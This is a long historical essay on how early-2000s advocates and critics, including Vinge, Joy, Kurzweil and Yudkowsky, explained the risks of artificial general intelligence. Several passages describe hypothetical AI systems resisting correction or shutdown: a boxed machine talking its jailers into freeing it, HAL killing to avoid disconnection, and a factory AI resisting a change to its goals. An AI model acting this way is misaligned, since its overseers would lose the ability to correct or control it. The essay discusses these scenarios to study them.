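# How the Risks of Artificial General Intelligence Were Explained to the Public and to Governments in the Early 2000s

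## The AGI risk argument and its audiences around 2000

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks a person can do. In 2000 no such machine existed, and hardly anyone used the term. But a small group of technologists, philosophers and self-taught researchers argued that such machines could arrive within decades, would soon surpass human intelligence, and might then end human control of the world, or human life. Over the next eight years or so, some of them took the argument to the public, the press and governments. It is hard to judge how well they explained it, because the danger was unfamiliar and the computers most people knew showed little sign of it.

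The argument has four steps:

1. Machines could come to match people at intellectual work.
2. Machines that good could design better machines, or rewrite themselves, and so leave people behind.
3. Such machines need not share human goals.
4. A machine far more capable than people, with other goals, could do great harm without any malice.

The case for expecting human-level machines rested mostly on hardware. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University, extrapolated the steady growth of computing power and concluded that greater-than-human intelligence would appear within thirty years (Vinge, 1993). He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. At a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, most participants expected computers to match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years.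 A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assume, which could mean that the computers of the day fell short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge acknowledged that, if so, greater-than-human intelligence might never appear. Even with enough computing power, somebody would still have to write the software, which he expected to take many false starts.

The argument from self-improvement is the neatest and takes only a few lines. The British statistician I. J. Good gave it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers started from Good's paragraph when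 he restated the case for philosophers decades later in *The Singularity*.

The paragraph leaves out how fast machines would improve. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress could be slow or stop. Vinge addressed speed by analogy. People solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can try things out in their heads, and he argued that machines running such trials faster still would outpace us by a similar margin. Advocates came to call the very fast version a hard takeoff. The analogy makes runaway improvement conceivable, but nobody could derive a rate from it.

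Good worried early on that a machine might not do what people want. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of these ideas, quotes him in 1959 on the importance of giving machines the aim of serving human beings. By 1970 he was warning that an off switch might not help, since a clever machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and later replace them with robots. He therefore advised watching the machine's "motivation", as one does with politicians. Vinge argued more bluntly that such a machine would be no more our tool than we are the tools of rabbits.

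These passages are warnings more than explanations, since neither shows in any detail where a machine's goals would come from or why they would go wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who would later do much to supply that detail, was twenty and self-taught in January 2000 and wasn't yet pressing the point. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) urged people to build a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he thought nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of molecules) was more likely to destroy humanity and wanted AI to get there first. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* places his realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality somewhere between 2000 and 2003. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), his long treatment of how AI and human psychology might differ, came out during that period. The least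 intuitive part of the argument was therefore also the least developed, which made the argument awkward to present to the public.

The idea that an AI could harm people without malice is simple but easily misunderstood. A later Singularity Institute paper argued that human survival requires scarce resources, and that an AI indifferent to people could compete with them for those resources. Fiction had already described another way that harm could occur without malice. In Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), which lukeprog lists, machines built to guard people from harm follow the order so thoroughly that they lobotomise anyone who resists. Vinge thought that confining the machine wouldn't work either. He compared it to a person whose jailers think a million times more slowly, and who, over some years of their own time, would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened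 to set them free.

### From Good to Kurzweil

Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He raised the danger only in a proviso, that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it. Vinge focused on that danger and thought human extinction was possible. He also thought it was hopeless to try to prevent such machines, because any government that banned the work would only ensure that someone else built them first.

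Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, conceded in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten our existence, but he favoured building them anyway because he thought only a fast-growing culture could expect to survive asteroids and plagues. In 1999, Moravec's *Robot* and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* presented similar forecasts to general readers in a largely hopeful tone. Anyone who wanted to sound a warning in 2000 therefore had the odd problem that the idea's main popularisers were mostly looking forward to the machines.

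### The advocates

Much of the discussion took place on email lists. The Extropians list, which began in 1991, drew people who hoped technology would remake the human condition. SL4, a list about superintelligence and threats to human survival, had its first message in February 2000. Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000 (the date given by Timelines). The institute, a US nonprofit, became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013.

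None of the three held an academic post. Yudkowsky had never attended college, and the introduction to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* describes his writing as having "the arrogance of the autodidact", though it considers this part of his charm. Vinge and Moravec had standing from their universities and Kurzweil from his companies, but the new organisation couldn't gain the same standing just by making a related argument.

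The Singularity Institute began as an effort to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, the purpose it gave on its tax forms, rather than as a campaign. In April 2001 Yudkowsky, in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, described its outreach as beginning to "evangelize" Friendly AI, his term for AI whose goals stay beneficial as it improves itself, to other AI projects, which meant to programmers. Timelines lists no executive director before March 2004 and no advocacy director before that April, so for most of four years explaining the argument to outsiders seems to have been nobody's main job.

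### A field with a record of failed promises

Anyone who raised the subject in 2000 had to contend with decades of earlier forecasts. The encyclopedia article *Artificial general intelligence* states that the first generation of AI researchers expected human-level machines within a few decades; one of them, Herbert Simon, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Vinge gave specific dates for his own prediction partly because a critic, Charles Platt, had pointed out that for three decades enthusiasts had kept giving the same estimate of thirty years.

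*2001 Double Take* (Garfinkel, 1997) shows how progress in AI looked to an informed outsider. Simson Garfinkel wrote the article for *Wired* to mark the fictional birthday of HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and went through HAL's abilities one at a time. Some of the progress was real and profitable. After more than forty years of research, AT&T had a system that could recognise six spoken words over the telephone, and it saved the company about $150 million a year. Progress on common sense was slower than expected. In 1983 Doug Lenat had believed that after ten years of work Cyc, his database of everyday facts, could start learning English unsupervised, but more than thirteen years into the project his staff were still entering the facts by hand.

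Garfinkel concluded that nobody in the 1960s knew how to build an intelligent computer, and that this was still largely true. He still expected a thinking machine eventually, perhaps in thirty years. But a reader of the article could reasonably decide that superintelligence would not be a problem in their lifetime.

Because of this reputation, many researchers preferred labels such as machine learning or knowledge-based systems for work that an earlier generation would have called AI. Yudkowsky called the promise of replacing human experts a "minefield" and proposed to sell AI first as an unobtrusive tool for debugging software. People who wanted human-level machines had no respectable term for them. Ben Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on the subject around 2002 under the working title "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial.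 Kurzweil's phrase, "strong AI", had a different meaning in philosophy and implied that everyone else's systems were weak. Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for Goertzel, suggested "artificial general intelligence", and the book came out under that title in 2005.

Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud, a Maryland researcher, had used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997. Gubrud's paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, warns that advanced AI and molecular manufacturing would set off an unstable arms race between states. It is not about machines with aims of their own.

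The advocates did have the word "Singularity", but it worked badly for them. Vinge used it to mean the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable. Others used it for fast technological change in general, and Yudkowsky eventually told readers of his website to forget the word because it had picked up "unsavory connotations".

Meanwhile, most people had met the subject at the cinema, through HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films. HAL illustrates the argument better than one might expect. In Garfinkel's retelling, the computer kills because the crew's plan to disconnect it would jeopardise the mission, which is close to harm without malice. The film also has a direct link to the argument, since its director, Stanley Kubrick, consulted Good about computers, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of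 the Technological Singularity*. But a viewer could as easily conclude that HAL had gone berserk, and the *Terminator* machines wage open war on humanity. The films made the danger familiar but attached the wrong motive to it, so advocates had to bring up hostile robots to explain that the argument was not about them.

### Three audiences, and three meanings of "understanding"

The public, the press and lawmakers needed different things from an explanation. People had to decide whether to worry at all. Reporters needed a story that fit the available space and a source their editors would accept. Lawmakers needed to know when the danger would arrive and what they could do about it, but Vinge, for one, was telling them that no law would work.

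*The Plan to Singularity* is unusually frank about which audiences Yudkowsky wanted to reach. He wanted programmers and internet millionaires to hear the whole idea, but he wanted "no interference from politicians" and no fad television programmes. He thought the general public could wait until a public controversy was coming anyway, and that maybe the Singularity should arrive without ever becoming a "public policy" issue, if that was possible. He also believed that a charity would lose its tax status by lobbying (US law permits a limited amount), so talking to Congress might require a separate organisation.

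Yudkowsky (2000) gave more practical advice about the press in *Memetics*, a list of ten rules posted the day after the plan. He told advocates to convey enough "future shock" for an audience to feel it but not enough to scare it away, and to put the caveats on linked web pages, because a 2,500-word article has no room for them. He marked large parts of the plan obsolete within the year, but it remains good evidence that one leading advocate started out aiming to find helpers and avoid making enemies, rather than to inform the public.

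"Public understanding" can mean having heard of the argument, being able to restate it correctly, or believing it, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

In December 1999 the columnist Michael Swaine told readers of *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a programmers' magazine, that the Singularity referred to the rapid pace of change and a resulting failure of prediction. He knew of the idea but left out superhuman intelligence, which Vinge considered its essence. *Re: What is the singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2001) reproduces a letter written to correct him. General reporters on deadline were probably even more likely than a technical columnist to miss the central point.

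Hal Finney's contribution to the *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), a debate on the Extropians list, is closer to comprehension, which does not require agreement. Finney took the popular comparison that superhuman minds will be to us as we are to insects, and explained that it would mean we could no more predict their behaviour than an insect could understand human society. He called the analogy attractive, and used his subject line to ask whether such minds are understandable.

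Bill Joy, the co-founder of Sun Microsystems, was among those who accepted the argument. He told readers of Wired (2000) that he had always considered sentient robots science fiction until he heard the case from Kurzweil, "someone I respected". Joy had met the idea before, but the source and the strength of the case were new.

### What would count as evidence

Suppose an advocate publishes an essay in March and a legislature holds a hearing on intelligent machines in June. The essay may have prompted the hearing, but so may a film released in April or a chess program's victory over a champion, or the legislators may have planned the hearing the year before. The essay had an effect only if the hearing would have gone differently or not happened without it. The order of events can't establish this, because it fits all of these explanations equally well.

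In his plan, Yudkowsky assumed as a rule of thumb that it takes at least 1,000 readers to produce one helpful supporter, an order-of-magnitude guess drawn from one of his websites. Even an exact count would not measure persuasion, because some of those supporters might have turned up anyway. He also expected an audience already comfortable with radical technology to produce about ten times as many supporters per reader. The same text could produce that increase, because it would come entirely from who was reading.

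In the cleanest test, researchers randomly assign people to read one version of the argument, another version, or something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same questions, with separate ones for awareness, comprehension and acceptance. Because the assignment is random, a difference in the answers larger than chance would produce must come from the text. Surveys before and after a campaign are weaker evidence, but they help if they include a similar group that the campaign did not reach.

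Nobody can run such an experiment on the audiences of 2000, and one run today would measure people who have lived with modern AI. The best available evidence for the early years is documentary, such as a bill that borrows an essay's wording or a speech in which a legislator names the book it draws on. Such records can link a particular message to a particular result, but they can't show whether a clearer message or a humbler messenger would have achieved more.

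## 2000: Bill Joy's warning and the replies to it

The response to Bill Joy's article in *Wired* is better documented than the response to any earlier warning about intelligent machines. People replied in print within weeks and argued with him in public, so we can see what they took from the article. Joy warned about three technologies at once and proposed that people give up parts of them, so readers took away a somewhat different argument from Good and Vinge's.

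### Joy's argument

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) wrote that his worry began in a hotel bar in autumn 1998, where Kurzweil was telling the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or fuse with them. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy thought it understated the dangers, and one passage troubled him most.

The passage describes two futures in which machines do everything better than people. In the first, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until society is too complicated for people to run and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. This happens without anyone deliberately handing over power or any machine seizing it. In the second, a small elite controls the machines and no longer needs anybody else. Even a kind elite would have to engineer people to be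 content, reducing them to the status of domestic animals.

Joy turned the page and learned that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning. He began handing friends the book and watching them discover who had written the passage, and he surprised his own readers the same way. Opening a serious argument like this was risky, but the passage is also the article's clearest account of how people could lose control even if the machines had no malice.

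A second account, Moravec's *Robot*, compared robots to the northern placental mammals that wiped out nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years after a land bridge joined the Americas. Moravec expected robots in a completely free market to do much the same to people, by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. He thought taxes and laws might hold this off for a long while.

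Joy then grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because he saw the same danger, self-replication, in all three. A bomb explodes once, but a robot, an engineered germ or a molecular machine could make copies of itself. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and large facilities, while the new technologies would require mainly knowledge, which anyone can copy. A small group or one deranged person might therefore do what only states could do before. Joy imagined a terrorist releasing a designer plague. He also imagined what nanotechnologists called the "gray goo problem", a laboratory accident in which tiny replicators consume all life on Earth.

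Joy expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which would make an intelligent robot possible. He thought it was then only a small step to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself.

The discussion of robots is the weakest part of Joy's article. Good's machine was dangerous because it could improve itself, and a single machine with the wrong goals could do that without copying itself. Joy hardly discussed where a robot's goals would come from. He had spent his career trying to make software reliable, though, and he argued from that experience that people who can barely get simple programs to work will probably overestimate their ability to design a successor to humans.

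Joy used the history of nuclear weapons to show how work on a dangerous technology becomes hard to stop once it has begun. The physicists at Los Alamos started work on the bomb because they feared Hitler would get one, and they carried on after Germany surrendered. Before the first test, they estimated a three-in-a-million chance that it would set fire to the atmosphere, and they went ahead. A plan for international control failed at the United Nations, and by 1955 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs. Joy thought the new technologies would be harder to control than nuclear weapons, because companies were developing them for profit, whereas governments had run the nuclear work in their own laboratories and could detect radioactivity.

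Joy rejected colonising space as an escape because it would leave most people behind. He also rejected defensive shields, such as an artificial immune system for the biosphere, because they might be as dangerous as the threats they guarded against. He thought the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain knowledge. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, a policy that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 turned into international law.

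Joy admitted that a halt to dangerous research would be hard to enforce. Inspectors would have to check companies and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets, and scientists would have to swear an ethical oath and report colleagues who broke it. He never specified which robotics research should stop.

### Why this warning travelled

Little of this was new, and some people resented the fuss. In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, the nanotechnology enthusiast Tihamer Toth-Fejel observed that some people had become aware of the dangers much earlier, "possibly because we weren't busy building a successful computer company" (Toth-Fejel, 2000). Joy had already heard this complaint. When people told him that experts had written about all this before, he asked whether it had reached anybody.

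Joy's own experience suggests that even an attentive reader could miss a warning in a hopeful book. In the 1980s he read *Engines of Creation*, the book in which Eric Drexler introduced many readers to nanotechnology, and it left him feeling good about the future. When he reread it more than ten years later, he was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers.

Contemporaries mostly attributed the attention Joy's warnings received to his standing. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, cited Joy's credibility as a technologist and compared the effect to the stir that George Soros, the currency speculator, caused with vague criticism of capitalism. Karin (2000), replying as director of a national supercomputing partnership, introduced Joy as a former co-chair of the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee and mentioned the article's "buzz" and an interview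 on CNN. Joy had made his career in computing and had no obvious reason to disparage it, and he took care to explain that he was not a Luddite.

The warning also drew attention because it appeared in *Wired*, which had spent most of a decade as a "cheerleader for the digital age", as Brown and Duguid (2000) put it in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. Joy wrote for readers who had never heard of any of this, so he explained each technology as he introduced it, and he also wrote about his grandmother and *Star Trek*.

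It is hard to say how much each mattered, since they arrived together. The people who pointed to Joy's fame were often rivals who had been making similar points for years, and they had a motive to think their own explanations had been good enough.

Joy's article drew a wide response. In July 2000 *Wired*'s letters page, *Rants & Raves* (2000), reported an "overwhelming outpouring" of replies. *Not Giving Up* (Cascio, 2011) recalls a live debate between Cascio and Joy on a Seattle public radio station. By October, *Manifest Technology* (Dixon, 2000) was explaining the article to readers of a local paper in Princeton, New Jersey, under a headline about whether the future would be "Star Trek or Terminator?" The headline returned to film robots, though Joy's article had said very little about them.

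### The Stanford symposium

On 1 April 2000 Joy faced his critics at a Stanford University symposium on the question "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had organised it. Kevin Kelly, a *Wired* editor on the panel, later wrote in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100* that the question was serious, even though the event fell on April Fools' Day. An audience member estimated the crowd at 700 to 800 in a report on the event, Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100* (2000). People who couldn't get into the hall watched by video in a second room, which also filled up.

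Kurzweil spoke first and was the most optimistic. He predicted that by 2050 a thousand dollars would buy a computer at least as powerful as all human brains combined. Joy followed with his three threats and his case for relinquishment. In *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, csy reports that a Slashdot user who was there found the speech compelling but couldn't tell what form relinquishment would take.

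John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, doubted the timetable. He said that software had not kept pace with hardware, and that forecasts thirty years ahead had always failed unless a strong theory supported them. When he asked Joy how far operating systems had come in thirty years, Joy answered that their function was fixed, which did not really address his point. Holland was more sympathetic about the danger itself. According to Craig Kaplan's notes in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000), Holland proposed bodies to regulate the work and discuss its dangers, to avoid any mistake too big to recover from.

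John Koza, who used a kind of artificial evolution to produce computer programs, thought a human-level mind would take far more computing power than anyone had. Kelly hoped to train machines to be good citizens and didn't expect them to replace people. The astronomer Frank Drake talked mostly about radio telescopes.

The liveliest exchange of the day was about nanotechnology, although the audience had come to hear about robots. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnologist, argued against relinquishment, saying that a ban on research would leave people ignorant of what they were banning, that the "bad guys" would get the technology anyway, and that it could save lives. He thought the first thing to find out was whether nanotechnology would favour attackers or defenders. Joy asked him which side biological weapons favoured, and Merkle wasn't sure. Joy then polled the hall. By one commenter's estimate on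 the Slashdot page, about half thought nanotechnology favoured attack and a third thought it favoured defence, but over two thirds raised their hands when Merkle asked who wanted more study.

Moravec thought restraint was hopeless. In a talk transcribed in organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, he put the chance of stopping these technologies at "essentially zero", because small groups could develop them and any company that improved a process slightly would grow at its rivals' expense. If someone released an engineered disease, he expected a thousand times as many people to fight it as had created it. He estimated that the computers he could put in a robot were about as capable as a guppy, and expected it to take thirty or forty years to get from there to machines that reason.

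Late in the afternoon Kurzweil read out a mock press release in which Joy gave up all hardware and software development in case it harmed the world. The audience laughed. Half an hour later Kurzweil conceded that pressing ahead with everything without caution would probably be naive.

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, advertised the recordings in *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* and called the panel the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years. The panel is very weak evidence of expert opinion, though. Hofstadter acknowledged that he had invited no serious sceptics about machine intelligence, so the panelists' agreement that such machines were possible reflected how he had chosen them. One commenter on Slashdot found it "very disturbing" that some speakers were millionaires and dilettantes who had only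 recently taken up the subject, while researchers who had spent their careers building intelligent machines were not invited.

### Were intelligent machines close enough to worry about?

Raj Reddy, one of the critics Hofstadter left out, founded the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec worked. He told another meeting that none of the predictions of Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec would come true. According to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*, his reason was that he did not see society investing billions of dollars in robots that exceed human abilities.

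John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, called worries about robots premature. They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the common sense, language or learning ability of a five-year-old. They accused forecasters of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were easy. Joy's "small step" from an intelligent robot to a robot species was one of their examples. In a longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), they added that experts at a robotics conference at MIT had collectively rated the possibility of robots eventually displacing people at zero on a scale from zero to five.

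This was a fair description of the robots of 2000 but a much weaker forecast, because nobody could tell from the failures of the time how long those failures would last, and machines have since become good at conversation and at learning from examples. The MIT rating of zero is stranger, because "eventually" has no time limit. It looks more like a refusal to take the question seriously than an estimate.

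Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, focused on software. His essay *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000) appeared in the autumn of 2000 on *Edge*, a website where scientists debated one another, and that December in *Wired*, with a subtitle about "stupid software" saving the future (quoted in Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Cybernetic Totalism*, 2008). Lanier described a creed he called cybernetic totalism, whose most dramatic belief was that computers would soon overwhelm people and transform life on Earth, perhaps around 2020. He argued that somebody would have to write the program that started this, and that people had given no evidence that they could. Believers therefore had to hope that computers would somehow become clever on their own.

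In *One Half a Manifesto*, published on Edge, Lanier argued that AI was better understood as a belief system than as a technology, and that it was already doing harm by making people put up with bad programs. His example was people who borrow money they don't need to improve their credit ratings, making themselves stupid so that a simple program looks clever. He also answered Joy, reasoning that bad software would keep biological feats such as near-immortality expensive, and that if they ever became cheap, the weapons Joy feared would too.

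Joy and Lanier both thought software was fragile, but Lanier expected this to keep machines weak, while Joy expected it to make powerful machines go wrong. They could both be partly right, since a program can be unreliable and still capable enough to do damage. Lanier's stronger point was that nobody knew how to write the software for such powerful machines. But engineers later found they could train a system on large amounts of data instead of writing its abilities in by hand, which is close to what Lanier had mocked believers for expecting.

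### Could anyone stop them?

Kurzweil accepted most of Joy's premises. He wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible, and that he and Joy differed over the "granularity" of relinquishment. He thought it hopeless to give up a whole field such as nanotechnology, because miniaturisation led to it and thousands of separate projects were moving towards it. A broad ban, he argued, would push the work underground and leave the expertise to terrorists. It would also deny treatments to people with cancer and be "economic suicide" for any country that tried it, a phrase he also used in MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. He too quoted Kaczynski, to show how tightly the benefits and dangers of technology are tangled.

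He preferred narrow prohibitions. One would stop nanotechnologists from building anything that can replicate in the natural environment. Another would require replicators to get their instructions from a secure central server instead of carrying their own. For everything else he relied on defences, citing the example of computer viruses. People had once feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but he estimated that protective software had kept the damage far below 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers.

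Kurzweil saw part of the problem with this analogy. Computer viruses rarely kill anyone, so he argued that people would respond to a deadly replicator much more vigorously. But protective software improved because its makers could fail many times and try again, and people might not get a second chance against a sufficiently deadly replicator. The bigger omission concerns AI. Kurzweil asked who could guarantee that robots cleverer than people would stay friendly, but never answered. The specific safeguards he described were for germs and nanobots. A central server might control a mindless replicator, but it's hard to see it controlling a machine that can outthink the people who run the server.

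Brown and Duguid thought Joy had overlooked the ways society already restrained technology. In the 1950s enthusiasts expected every home to have a small nuclear reactor, but protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours drastically slowed the industry. Genetic engineering had looked unstoppable a year before Joy wrote, but since then consumers had boycotted modified food and Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds. Brown and Duguid compared Joy to Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population would outgrow the food supply. They argued that such warnings help to prevent the futures they describe because people act on them.

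Their longer essay added that nothing replicates without a suitable environment, so people can limit a replicator by controlling the conditions it needs. A virus that kills its hosts too quickly, for example, destroys its means of spreading. They also warned that exaggerating a threat does damage, as Malthus's arithmetic did when people used it to justify the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century.

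Joy had no good answer to the history, because he had left most of society out. But the examples favour Brown and Duguid more than the general case does. Reactors are large, expensive and easy to find, and Joy's point was that the new technologies would not be. Much of the opposition to nuclear power also followed the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and society can learn from an accident only if it survives it. The point about environments works best against gray goo. It is less reassuring about an intelligent machine, which might alter its surroundings to suit itself.

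The two sides also accused each other of arrogance. Joy had written that leading advocates of the new technologies lacked humility and common sense, and that his grandmother would have thought it very arrogant to design a replacement species. Max More replied in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* that people who propose something as unrealistic as global relinquishment should not lecture others about common sense. More was a founder of the Extropy Institute, which promoted the use of technology to transcend human limits, and he was annoyed that Joy had ignored twelve years of his movement's writing. He was also annoyed that Joy had compared himself in an interview to Einstein warning Roosevelt about the bomb. People accused Joy of self-importance even though he had better credentials than almost anyone who made the argument after him. Lanier hoped the cybernetic totalists would learn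 humility before their day came.

### What the article did for the argument about AI

Joy's warning raised more awareness of the subject than any other of its time. It made the subject acceptable to discuss by giving people who would never have read Good or Vinge a respectable name to cite. The charter for a 2003 congressional hearing cited him.

Joy's article did less to help readers understand the risk from AI. Grouping robots with germs and nanobots gave them some of the urgency of biology, where Joy could point to real products and real unease. But it also let critics deal with AI in a few paragraphs, as the most distant of the three threats, and it drew attention to self-replication, when the argument about AI depended on machines' goals. Someone could read Joy's article and several of the replies carefully and still not know why a machine might be dangerous without copying itself or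 hating anybody.

Joy's proposed ban further weakened his warning, because opponents who showed that a ban wouldn't work could seem to have shown that the danger wasn't real. Kurzweil agreed with Joy about most of the danger, but found that people still cast him as the optimist and Joy as the pessimist. In *One Half an Argument*, his reply to Lanier on Edge, Kurzweil remarked that it wasn't always clear Joy's manifesto had a hopeful other half.

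The Singularity Institute rejected relinquishment. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky objected to Joy's constant use of "we". He argued that a humanity united enough to decide against AI could much more easily end world hunger. A ban on cloning might do some good by keeping cloning rare, but a ban on AI would fail if anyone built one. As computers got cheaper, AI would come within reach of states outside the agreement, then small factions, and eventually a lone hacker. He suggested that anyone who thought the world could give up computing should first try to get it to give up nuclear weapons.

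This is a strong argument against a permanent ban but a weaker one against delay, since a few extra years might help people working on safety. Yudkowsky expected delay to make matters worse, because cheaper computing makes AI easier to build but not easier to build safely. His explanation of why people liked relinquishment was weaker, and unlikely to persuade readers who agreed with Joy. He attributed its appeal to an urge to meddle and a habit of flinching from unpleasant possibilities, offered no evidence for either, and doubted that its advocates would care if they made things worse.

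The institute wanted "selective support", which meant choosing the technology you would like to arrive first and speeding up its development. It chose Friendly AI. Yudkowsky thought this approach had an advantage over a ban because every supporter helped a little, whereas a ban achieved nothing until its backers had enough power to impose it. He made a separate case against regulation in a later dispute.

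Nine years later the institute had the same policy, but it answered Joy more politely and did not speculate about his motives. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) mentioned him as someone whose concern about AI had led him to propose global restrictions. They replied in a few sentences that safe AI could bring enormous benefits, and that those benefits, along with the competitive advantage of having AI, would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce.

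By dropping relinquishment, the institute separated the warning from the least popular proposal attached to it, but this left a message that was harder to explain. Joy feared that the technology might kill everyone, so he advised against building it. The institute agreed about the danger but proposed to build the technology first, which made sense only to someone who already understood what Friendly AI was and believed that a tiny organisation could produce it.

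## 2001–2002: Friendly AI explained to programmers and the press

In September 2000, Yudkowsky began writing an explanation of Friendly AI, intended as a small addition to an earlier paper on how to program a self-improving AI. Eight months later the addition was more than twice as long as the paper. Yudkowsky (2001) announced a 740-kilobyte draft on 18 April in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* and assured readers that it answered their question.

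The finished treatise, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, followed on 15 June. The institute's later typeset edition is about 280 pages long, including a 46-page glossary. Yudkowsky recommended reading it straight through, but pointed people in a hurry to shorter articles on the institute's website.

He wanted comments, but asked readers to check an indexed FAQ first because the institute had already heard many of the questions. This was reasonable for an organisation with one full-time employee, but it meant that someone with a simple doubt had to find it in the index, follow the reference into a very long document and learn its vocabulary before asking anyone. The preface to the June version conceded that the FAQ might still not settle the matter, but said it would at least show that someone had thought about it.

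The vocabulary was itself an obstacle. The announcement reproduced the whole table of contents, which included "subgoal stomp" (a subgoal overriding the purpose it should serve), "wireheading" (an AI tampering with its own sense of success), "shaper/anchor semantics" and "causal rewrite semantics". By June the last term had become "causal validity semantics". Three years later, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) replaced the treatise's account of what a Friendly AI should aim at, and opened with a "misleading terminology alert".

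In July 2001 a member of a mailing list paraphrased Friendly AI as "pre-programmed friendliness". Yudkowsky objected that a Friendly AI should absorb the way people develop and correct their goals, not just one person's goals at one moment. He offered "designed Friendly AI" instead, then warned that "designed-in" would be misleading too. He had a point, but if someone who followed these discussions couldn't restate the idea to his satisfaction, newspaper readers were unlikely to manage it.

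### What a reader had to learn

Readers first had to stop assuming that a clever machine would resent orders and look after itself, as people do. Yudkowsky argued that evolution gave people these tendencies, and that a program won't have them unless somebody puts them there. The institute's short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), which appeared on Kurzweil's website on 3 May, compares expecting them in a program to expecting pepperoni pizza to grow on palm trees. A program won't develop kindness or common sense by itself either.

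The treatise next explains goals, starting with a thermostat that keeps a room near 73 degrees by turning on the heat at 72 and the air conditioning at 74. A mind goes further. It compares the world as it is with the world it wants, predicts where each possible action would lead, and picks the one with the best result. A "supergoal" matters for its own sake, while a "subgoal" matters only because it helps achieve something else.

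The short article uses a car factory to show how this can go wrong. Suppose an AI has the supergoal of painting cars green, and the factory decides to switch to red. If the AI can predict its own behaviour, it will see that a new goal would lead it to paint cars red. That is a bad outcome under its current goal, so it will resist the change, even without pride or a survival instinct.

Yudkowsky's remedy was to have the AI treat its goals the way a sensible person treats beliefs. If a programmer types that the sky is blue, the AI should take the statement as evidence rather than unquestionable fact, since the programmer probably knows, and revise its belief when the programmer adds that the sky looks different at night. An AI with "probabilistic supergoals" would likewise take an order to paint cars green as evidence of what its programmers want, so it would see a correction to that order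 as help.

This idea is elegant and quick to explain, but incomplete. The AI accepts correction only because it believes that its goals came from people who may have made a mistake, so its designers must build in that belief and make sure it survives every time the AI rewrites itself. Yudkowsky called this the problem of "structure", meaning how to build an AI that wants to learn Friendliness. He separated it from "acquisition", the ability to learn Friendliness, and "content", getting particular decisions right. He thought theorising about content was fun but "worse than useless" without structure and acquisition, though most people would expect a book about friendly machines to be about content, as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics were.

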